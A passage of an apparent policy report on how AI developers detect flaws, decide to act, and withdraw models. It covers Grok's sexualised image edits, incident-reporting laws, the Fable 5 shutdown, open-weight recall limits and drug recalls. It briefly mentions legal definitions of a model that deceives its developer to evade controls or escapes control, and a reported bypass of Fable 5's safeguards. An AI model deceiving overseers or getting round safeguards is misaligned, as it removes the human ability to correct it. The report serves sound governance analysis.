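The rise from 0.8% to 16% made the fault about 370 times easier to detect by this measure. That may be why complaints became hard to ignore only in the last days of August. The doubling is an assumption, and the real effect on complaints could have been larger or smaller.

If Anthropic's engineers had compared misrouted requests directly with the others, they would have needed only about 23,500 misrouted ones to detect the flaw. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, they would have found that many among 2.9 million requests, instead of the 246 million needed without the comparison. But they could make this comparison only if they already suspected the routing. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the goblins until it sorted the answers by personality. A developer can automate part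 of this work by recording the server, model version, settings and type of user for every request, then checking each group separately. However, making more comparisons also produces more false alarms.

When 20 changes have gone live together, engineers can look for the cause of a fault by undoing half of them, seeing whether the fault disappears, and repeating the process with the half that contains it. Five rounds would be enough if a single change were responsible and the fault appeared reliably. Anthropic's compiler bug did not appear reliably, so a good answer after undoing a change proved little. In the GPT-4o update, the fault probably came from several changes acting together. A developer that tested each change alone could find nothing wrong, and 20 changes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

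## How long it takes to decide to act

A flaw usually stays in the product while its developer decides what to do about it, as Claude Code's lower reasoning setting did for 34 days. In January 2026, anyone on X could see what was wrong with Grok's image editing, but the company took about a week to limit the feature and almost two weeks to block its worst use.

### Grok's image editing

X users can ask Grok's account to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, X let users edit other people's photographs this way without their permission. The feature reached users on 29 December, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, although Harrison Dupré writes in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* that Musk announced it on 24 December. The underlying weakness was already present by May 2025,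 when the news site 404 Media reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" on request (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

Use of Grok surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. One count of requests peaked at about 199,600 on 2 January. That count probably covers only requests to undress people or change their clothes, since Grok was posting an average of about 490,000 images a day.

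Musk knew about the problem by then. He responded with a laughing emoji on 2 January and warned the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that Grok's account posted "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". But a chatbot writes that account's posts, so this may not have been a company statement. India's IT ministry had already given X 72 hours to report what it was doing, and French prosecutors had promised to investigate.

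X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use it to undress people in pictures, and people could still do so for free on Grok's website. Lawmakers and victims called the limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using Grok's account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing (Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Grok's separate app and website still produced such images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting them.

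If X recognised the flaw on 2 January, it took six or seven days to decide on the first limit and about 12 to decide on the broader block. Withdrawal was probably quick, because the feature ran on the company's own servers.

### Two estimates of the number of images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. Using an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the total gives about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which gives an estimated 23,000 such images in the total.

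A sample of 20,000 is large enough to measure the 65% to within about one percentage point. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Any mistakes by the AI tool would add to the error in both figures.

Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find pictures of women and the other to identify which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% of posts contained sexualised images of women, and applied that share to all 4.4 million posts. Their estimate is lower mainly because it leaves out men and was deliberately cautious. A third group, the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images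 and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire".

None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell whether Grok had edited a real photograph or invented a person, whether the original was already revealing, or whether the person had agreed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so it would probably cover Musk's picture of himself. An AI-generated summary on an OECD website, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, describes all 3 million as non-consensual. The number of non-consensual images is unknown but must be large, since words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini" were common in the requests that AI Forensics' *Flash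 Report* collected.

### What one day would have prevented

Three million sexualised images in 11 days is an average of about 273,000 a day, including about 2,100 of children. At that rate, stopping the feature one day earlier would have prevented about 273,000 of them. The New York Times estimate works out to 200,000 images of women a day.

But the rate rose sharply during those 11 days. The difference between the two totals suggests that Grok produced only about 200,000 images in total on 29 and 30 December. If 65% of images were sexualised throughout, the number of sexualised images rose from about 65,000 a day on those two days to an average of about 318,000 a day over the next nine. Stopping the feature before 31 December would therefore have prevented about 95% of the sexualised images.

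If X had acted one day earlier, it would have cut only the last day of the surge, when the number of images could have been well above or below the daily average. X's limit also let subscribers continue, so imposing it a day earlier would have prevented only some of that day's images. Images already posted continued to cause harm after the feature ended. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

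### Why developers wait

A popular feature brings in users and money while it stays on. On 6 January, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and no public evidence shows that X waited because of the traffic, but the post shows that the company had something to lose by acting. X also held that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make, and a company with that view has less reason to change its product.

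Most of the people who pay for a delay are not the ones who decide on it. Let *p* be the chance that a suspected flaw is real, *H* the harm it does each day if it is, and *C* the daily cost of withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is worthwhile for society if:

**p × H > C**

If the harm *H* is ten times the cost of withdrawal *C*, the developer should act once it thinks the flaw is more than 10% likely. But if the developer bears the whole cost of withdrawal and only a fifth of the harm, through lost customers, lawsuits and fines, it has a financial reason to act only when the flaw is more than 50% likely. If it bears less than a tenth of the harm, it has no financial reason to act even when it is certain. Many of the women in Grok's pictures had never used Grok, so they couldn't punish xAI by cancelling a subscription.

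Users can also press a developer to keep a flawed model, as ChatGPT's subscribers did with GPT-4o. Developers also take longer to act when they don't know what is causing a problem. Anthropic's engineers had no obvious change to reverse until they traced the 2025 complaints about Claude to their source.

### When waiting is reasonable

A developer that withdrew a model at every sign of trouble would rarely have one in service, because even a sound model sets off false alarms. Each withdrawal would disturb people who rely on the model, whether for work or emotional support. The older version may also have worse flaws, and a hurried switch can introduce new ones, as OpenAI feared when it restored the earlier GPT-4o.

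Because withdrawing a model is disruptive, it can be sensible to investigate a suspected flaw first. Suppose withdrawal does 5 units of harm immediately, even if the model is later restored, plus 1 unit for each day the model is unavailable. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is flawed, and one day of tests would settle the question. Withdrawing the model during the tests would do 6 units of harm. If the flaw would do 10 units of harm a day, leaving the model in service would do 3 units of expected harm, with 2 from the flaw itself and 1 from the 20% chance of having to withdraw the model anyway, so the developer should test first. If the flaw would do 40 units of harm a day, the expected harm from waiting would be 9 units, and the developer should withdraw the model before testing.

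Few of these reasons applied to Grok. The cause was obvious, because the feature was doing what users asked. The feature was only days old, so few people could have come to depend on it, and X could switch it off without withdrawing the whole chatbot. A pause would have stopped people from making harmless edits to pictures of themselves or their pets, but only until X added a safeguard. A developer with doubts about a flaw can often reduce the harm by turning off one feature while it investigates.

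### How long authorities take

Governments also need time to decide. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, before X's broader restriction, and Malaysia followed the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, urgently contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It was still gathering evidence nine months later and had not issued a provisional finding, according to the 14 October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

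Ofcom must show the company its provisional findings and consider the reply before making a final decision. This protects companies from hasty penalties, which can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, but the process is far too slow to stop a flaw that does most of its harm in two weeks. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court for an interim order requiring internet providers to block a site. The investigation may still affect how X and other companies handle the next flaw.

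Legislators face a similar choice, which the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate AI too early may fix ineffective rules in place, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. In 2025, California chose to require companies to disclose more about their models, including serious incidents.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

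California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and its deadlines will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice that many large providers have signed sets specific time limits.

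| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Deciding that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
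| EU code of practice | Becoming aware that the model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. SB 53, as published by Counsel Stack, counts from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer could argue that the clock has not started because its investigation has not yet established that one occurred. The New York law leaves less room for that argument, because a reasonable belief that an incident occurred is enough to start the 72 hours (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)).

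In both states, most of these deadlines start only after somebody has been hurt. New York counts an incident as critical if a stolen or altered model, or one that has escaped control, causes death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. To count as catastrophic, a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An incident also counts as critical if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this greatly increases a catastrophic risk. California's definition is much the same. Grok's images and GPT-4o's flattery would almost certainly not have qualified in either state.

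The EU code is broader because it covers serious harm to mental health and violations of fundamental rights. But even if it had covered Grok's images, a company that learned of the incident on 2 January would have had until 17 January to report it, three days after X announced its broader block.

None of these reporting rules requires the developer to withdraw the model. In the earlier example of a flaw that causes 2,500 harmful answers a day, a developer could leave the model in service for the 15 days California allows for reporting, and the flaw would cause 37,500 harmful answers before the report was due. Businesses that use the model would not learn of the flaw from the report, because California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028.

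A developer that misses the deadline in California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York will charge up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's penalties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which take in more than $1 million a day. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to change a decision about a profitable product, though a developer may still want to avoid the publicity.

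Powers to stop a model come from other laws. The AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly. On 18 November 2026, his administration recommended giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This would need new legislation, and California bills usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Without that vote, a bill passed in 2027 would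 normally apply from January 2028.

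## How a model is withdrawn, and what withdrawal cannot undo

A developer that decides to act on a flaw has to choose how far to restrict the model. It can keep the model in service with new instructions or switch it off for everyone. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the first systematic account of these choices for advanced AI models. Its list runs from blocking individual users to destroying the model. A developer can also combine measures, for example by moving most users to an older version while emergency services keep the current one.

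### From new instructions to a shutdown

The quickest remedy is usually to change the system prompt, which requires no training and can take effect almost at once. OpenAI made such a change on the Sunday night of the flattery incident, before starting the slower return to the earlier GPT-4o. But the behaviour remains in the weights, so new instructions may only make it rarer. They can also worsen performance on unrelated tasks, as Commey's general rules did. A change to ChatGPT's system prompt also doesn't affect applications that use the same model through the API with their own instructions.

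A filter works from outside the model and blocks dangerous material, such as malicious code or the genetic sequence of a virus. A developer that already runs a filter can tighten it quickly, but training a new one may take days or weeks. The main drawback is false alarms. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless message in 1,000 would block 2.5 million a day to stop the 2,500 harmful answers in the earlier example. A filter also needs a recognisable pattern to detect, and a flattering answer may seem reasonable without the rest of the conversation.

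A rollback removes everything an update changed, so the developer doesn't have to understand the fault first. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about a day. Users lose the update's improvements along with its flaw, and any older flaw that the update had corrected comes back. O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing the previous version too if the developer can't tell whether it is sound. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models already in use, includes rollback as the last step of a procedure for updates. In an earlier step, the new version runs in "shadow" mode, which usually means that it answers copies of real requests while users still see the old version's answers. Keeping both versions running makes it easy to switch back but takes extra computing capacity.

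Restricting access can mean closing one account or limiting how many messages each user can send. A message limit works best when failures are concentrated among heavy users. In the earlier example of 100 users, one person sent 60 messages a day and experienced two thirds of all failures. A cap of ten messages a day would reduce total messages by 14% and failures by 56%. The cap would prevent far fewer failures if they were spread evenly, and it would severely disrupt business applications that send thousands of requests.

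A developer that runs a model itself can stop any kind of flaw by shutting the model down, but this also stops everything that depends on the model. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early cases: Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic posts, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it invented facts. Both were too new for businesses to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate more once their models were part of many other products. They recommended agreeing on substitutes with important customers in advance and writing the right to withdraw a model into contracts. Otherwise, a company that had promised to keep the service running could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

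Somebody must have the authority to shut a model down at any hour. In one invented scenario, a model starts giving large numbers of unrelated answers during the night. Access closes automatically for most customers once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, and the security team shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep. This kind of trigger suits sudden, widespread failures, but a flaw that appeared once in a million messages would never set it off.

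Developers' plans for withdrawing models still had gaps years later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework in which one developer promised to pause development when necessary and to remove a model from the market as a last resort, but did not specify exactly what would trigger either step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called for standard, tested instructions on when to revoke API access or return to an earlier version.

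### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while a small number of trusted partners used Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it.

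The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking access from other countries would not have been enough. It also took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Business customers made it even harder to separate users. When a company's software sends a request through the API, Anthropic may see only the company's account, not the employee who typed the question. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that a foreign employee's use of a controlled model can count as an export even if the employee is in the United States and uses the model indirectly, through internal tools or automated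 agents. The firm knew of no earlier case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension at about 8:50 pm, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). But Willison (2026), a programmer, could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and it received a normal answer at 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. That interval includes the time Anthropic needed to decide how to comply, and other accounts may have lost access earlier or later.

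Other companies then had to remove the models from their own services. The table combines Willison's result with copies of company notices in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) and Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Only Pingoru gives a time zone, UTC. The conversions to Eastern time assume that the others also use UTC.

| Service | Eastern time | What customers got instead |
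|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cloud | Notice at 9:26 pm | No access to either model in any region, but Opus 4.8 still available |
| Anthropic's API | Error at 9:59 pm | An error message recommending Opus 4.8 |
| Notion, a workplace app | Notice at 11:04 pm | Custom agents that used Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 |
| Netlify's AI gateway | Notice at 4:25 am on 13 June | Failed requests |

Notion's customers could keep working with a less capable model, but an application that called the API directly and had no substitute in its code would have failed. According to Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, the gateway's customers could still use other Anthropic models, but Vercel didn't know whether Fable 5 would return.

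This was an easy test in one respect, because the models had been available for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on them. Shutting down a model just as suddenly after thousands of applications had used it for a year would break many more of them, since developers often replace retired models late even with months of notice. Greenberg Traurig also warned companies that their own policies, contracts or testing rules might require a review before they sent work to a substitute model.

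The shutdown was fast, but whether it was justified is disputed. Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness. In its tests, several less capable models found the software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some people saw the order as punishment in a wider dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by stressing how dangerous its models were.

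A developer that bears little of the harm from a flaw may wait too long to withdraw a model, while a government may act too soon because it loses little directly from a shutdown. The losses in this case included about two weeks in which Anthropic's partners could not use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after Notion's customers had been without it for almost 19 days.

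Anthropic had trained a new filter in the meantime. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. If 1% of attempts still got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, although Anthropic says the answers in these cases lack the detail an attacker would need. Anthropic might have been able to keep Fable 5 in service by tightening its existing filters on the first evening, but the order did not allow a partial measure.

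### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI needed two attempts to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After the company brought it back in August 2025, some subscribers said they needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI responded by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more adjustable personalities. It retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it.

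OpenAI justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But only paying customers could choose it, and the earlier estimate of 900,000 people a day is equivalent to 1.8% of ChatGPT's 50 million consumer subscribers. The number who used it at least occasionally must have been higher.

Some ChatGPT users tried to keep GPT-4o by making their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model remained in the API after it disappeared from ChatGPT, so anyone with an API account could connect it to their own chat window. The November 2024 snapshot will stay available in the API for eleven months after the retirement from ChatGPT.

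Users want most faults repaired as much as the developer does, but GPT-4o's remaining users often valued the manner that OpenAI had been trying to correct. The most attached users may have been at greatest risk from the model's flattery, but a sudden withdrawal could also hurt them most.

The delay added few harmful answers to the total. At 3.6 messages a day and one harmful answer per million, 900,000 users would receive about three harmful answers a day, compared with 2,500 across ChatGPT in the earlier example. The real number may well have been higher, because people who chose GPT-4o for company probably talked to it more often and about more sensitive subjects.

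### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw these models because they or their partners controlled the servers. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can copy. Its developer can delete the original, publish a warning or release a repaired version, but cannot change the copies other people already have. It also can't ban users or monitor what they do on their own machines. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this loss of control as permanent. Users can often remove the model's learned refusals as well.

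In April 2024, a Microsoft team published the weights of WizardLM-2, then took them down about a day later because it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files, and they soon put copies back online.

Popular models now spread on a far larger scale, and Alibaba could hardly contact everyone who has copied or modified one of its Qwen models. The Qwen family includes more than 460 open models, and other developers have made over 300,000 modified versions, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported 3 billion downloads in six months, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives more than 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms. About 2.045 billion of these came in 2026 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million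 for Meta's. Downloads are not a count of users, since one company's servers may download the same files many times.

A repaired version helps only those who install it. Suppose 1,000 companies run a flawed open-weight model, and each month 10% of those still using it replace it. After a year, about 280 would still be using it. The total harm would be the same as if all 1,000 had used it for ten months and then stopped together. Anyone who wanted the flaw, for instance because it made the model easier to misuse, would never replace it.

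Licences do little to help developers withdraw a model. Google reserved the right to remotely restrict use of the first three generations of its open-weight Gemma models, but Gemma 4 has a permissive licence without that condition (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*). Courts have not yet tested many of the special conditions that developers attach to their weights. Even a clear right to stop someone from using a model doesn't help the developer find a private copy.

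Size limits the spread of the largest models somewhat. The weights of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). Running such a model takes expensive hardware, so many people will use it through a hosting company. A government could order hosting companies to drop a flawed model. This would greatly reduce the model's reach but would not affect private copies.

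The safest time to find a flaw is therefore before the weights are public. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers of the most advanced models first offer them only through controlled access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient time. Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot published its weights 11 days later. Even if the public had used the model for a few days before Willison's article, the trial would have been shorter than the roughly four weeks that Anthropic's routing fault went unrecognised.

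Permanent copies also have advantages. A provider can't silently change or retire a model that a business runs on its own machines. The order of 12 June would not have interrupted a company that relied on its own copy of Qwen.

### How close open-weight models are to the leading closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by taking an open-weight model's score on a broad index of abilities and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

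The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI found a gap of four to seven months for models released in the spring and early summer, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI tested only two open-weight models, and its simulated networks had no active defenders.

Raschka's scores also show how little time withdrawing a closed model can gain. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on 4 November, scored 337 on the index. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable 5 must have scored lower. Less than five months after the US government forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, anyone could download a model with a higher overall score, and no government could recall it. Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be weaker than Fable 5 at hacking. But if a closed model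 has a dangerous ability, withdrawing it mainly gives defenders some months to prepare before an open-weight model has the same ability.

### Outputs already in use

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between containment, which limits the spread of harm from an incident, and remediation, which fixes its cause. If someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen and has circulated the design, containment has failed, but repairing the model can still stop other people from getting similar help.

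Published images are also difficult to contain. X could delete Grok's pictures from its own site but not from the phones of people who had saved them, and anyone with a saved copy can post it again elsewhere, so a victim may have to report the same image many times.

Faulty code is easier to correct in principle, because software projects normally keep a record of every change. But that record may not show which model wrote a particular line. Once programmers have merged the code into a product, other code may come to depend on it, so removing it can cause new faults. Customers who run their own copies also have to install the fix.

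Correcting a model's past decisions can take far more work than withdrawing the model. Suppose a lender's model makes 2,000 decisions a day for 30 days, and a flaw causes it to get one in 1,000 wrong. It would make 60 wrong decisions among 60,000. If staff needed ten minutes to review each decision, checking all 60,000 would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working for a year.

The lender could instead run all the cases through a repaired model and review only those where the answer changed. If the two models disagreed on 2% of ordinary cases and on all 60 wrong ones, staff would need 210 hours to check about 1,260 cases. This works only if the lender has kept the original applications and a record of which model version decided each one. It would also miss any mistake that both models made. A corrected decision may come too late for an applicant who has already lost the house they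 wanted to buy.

Agents create a further problem because they can take many actions before anyone notices a fault. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure", systems that let people cancel or reverse an agent's actions, such as a mistaken payment. In 2024, Patil and colleagues built software that can return to a previously saved state. Such tools have to be in place before the agent acts, and they work best for changes within a system that the owner controls. A company can restore a database from a backup, but it can't take back a confidential file that an agent has already sent to a competitor.

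## How recalls of drugs, vehicles and devices compare

Drug companies, carmakers and device manufacturers have recalled faulty products for decades, and regulators have recorded much of what happened. Like AI incidents, these recalls have a detection time, a decision time and a withdrawal time, but at least one of the three is usually years long.

### Vioxx

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis that Merck sold as Vioxx, on 20 May 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

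The first strong evidence of Vioxx's heart risk came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to show that the drug was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The results, published in November 2000, showed that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and bowel injuries but more heart attacks (0.4% against 0.1%). Because the trial had no placebo group, the investigators could suggest that naproxen had protected the heart rather than that Vioxx had harmed it. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, the FDA's advisory committee took almost two years to hold its first meeting on the risk. FDA staff wrote two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001, but the agency required only new precautions on the label (*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*).

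Hospital records contained signs of the problem even earlier. *The Tell-Tale Heart* reviewed past admissions to two Boston hospitals and found that heart attack admissions were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. The excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. But the researchers already knew which illness to check. They counted a rise of two standard deviations as unusual, and chance produces one about every 44 months for a single illness, so a hospital tracking 100 illnesses would see about two such rises in an average month.

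European health records also showed a strong link between Vioxx and heart attacks from the third quarter of 2000, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Heart attacks among Vioxx users were 4.5 times as common as expected, though that ratio was probably too high because people with arthritis tend to be older. A later American study by David Graham and colleagues compared Vioxx with celecoxib, a similar drug, and found that the odds of serious heart disease were 1.47 times as high with Vioxx at ordinary doses and 3.58 times as high at larger ones. The odds ratio for naproxen was 1.14, which counts against the idea that naproxen protects the heart. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* reports these figures but interprets the naproxen result as evidence of protection.

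Estimates of the total harm differ widely. A later trial, APPROVe, found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients without a history of heart disease. Multiplying that by 80 million patients gives about 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This is probably too high, since trial patients could take the drug for up to three years and many ordinary patients must have taken it for only a few weeks. Graham and colleagues estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives their estimate as up to 120,000 cases, with 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. In Graham and colleagues' own data, 27% of cases were fatal, which would mean 24,000 to 38,000 deaths.

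Vioxx was on sale for 64 months, 46 of them after the VIGOR results were published. If patients had used it at a constant rate, 72% of the harm would have occurred after that. The real share may have been higher, because use in the European databases did not peak until early 2004.

### How long other drugs stayed on sale

Vioxx was withdrawn quickly by the standards of the drug industry. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson reviewed nearly every prescription medicine they could find that a company or regulator had withdrawn for safety reasons between 1953 and 2013.

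| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The medians in the first two rows don't add up to the third because the middle drug is different in each row. For a quarter of the drugs launched after 1960, at least eight years passed between the first report and the first withdrawal. Drugs whose side effects were reported sooner were not withdrawn any faster after that report.

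Newer drugs had shorter intervals between launch and withdrawal, but the study's design exaggerates the difference. A drug launched in 2005 could enter the sample only if it was withdrawn by 2013, so its interval could be at most eight years. The sample also leaves out harmful drugs that stayed on sale with a warning.

Only 43 of the drugs (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) in just one country. Withdrawals were least common in Africa. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* describes medicines that some governments still listed as essential after others had withdrawn them.

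The evidence behind these decisions was often weak. In 71% of cases, the best evidence was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. A few reports can be enough if the illness is unusual, but they are much less useful for heart attacks, which many older people have anyway.

Most drug safety problems lead to a warning rather than a withdrawal. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later needed a significant safety action, most often a new boxed warning, which is the FDA's most prominent kind (cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*). Only three were withdrawn from the market. The median time from approval to the first safety action was 4.2 years.

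Drugs that the FDA approves on early evidence seem to need safety actions more often. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years, and two left the market for safety reasons (*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Cancer drugs are unusually toxic, and this count includes ordinary new warnings, so the gap between 69% and a third is weak evidence of the effect of speed alone.

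### Ignition switches and airbags

Cars need no official approval before manufacture in the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains. Cars are more like AI models in this respect than drugs are.

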